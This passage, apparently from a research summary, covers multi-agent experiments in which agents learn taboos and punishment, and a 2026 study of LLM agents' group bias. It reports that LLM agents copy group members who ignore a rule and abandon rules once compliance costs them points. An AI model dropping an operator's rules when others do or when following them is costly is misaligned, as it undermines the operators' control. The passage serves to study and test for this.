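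Agents did better when the poisonous berry was taboo, because avoiding punishment was easier to learn than avoiding a delayed illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved results in the middle stages of training. The environment supplied the rules and marked the offenders, so the agents never had to agree on what counted as an offence. Each justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points.

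Such signals may influence language models as well as inform them. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that agents tend to copy what they have seen their group do. Newcomers who see members ignoring a silly rule may start to ignore it too.

In the same research, a bare group label strongly affected whom the agents favoured when they gave up nothing by giving, but the effect largely disappeared once they could keep the points for themselves. Agents may likewise follow a rule that requires no sacrifice but abandon one that does, so an operator shouldn't rely too much on the first kind. An operator who wants to know whether agents will make a sacrifice should test them with a rule that requires one.
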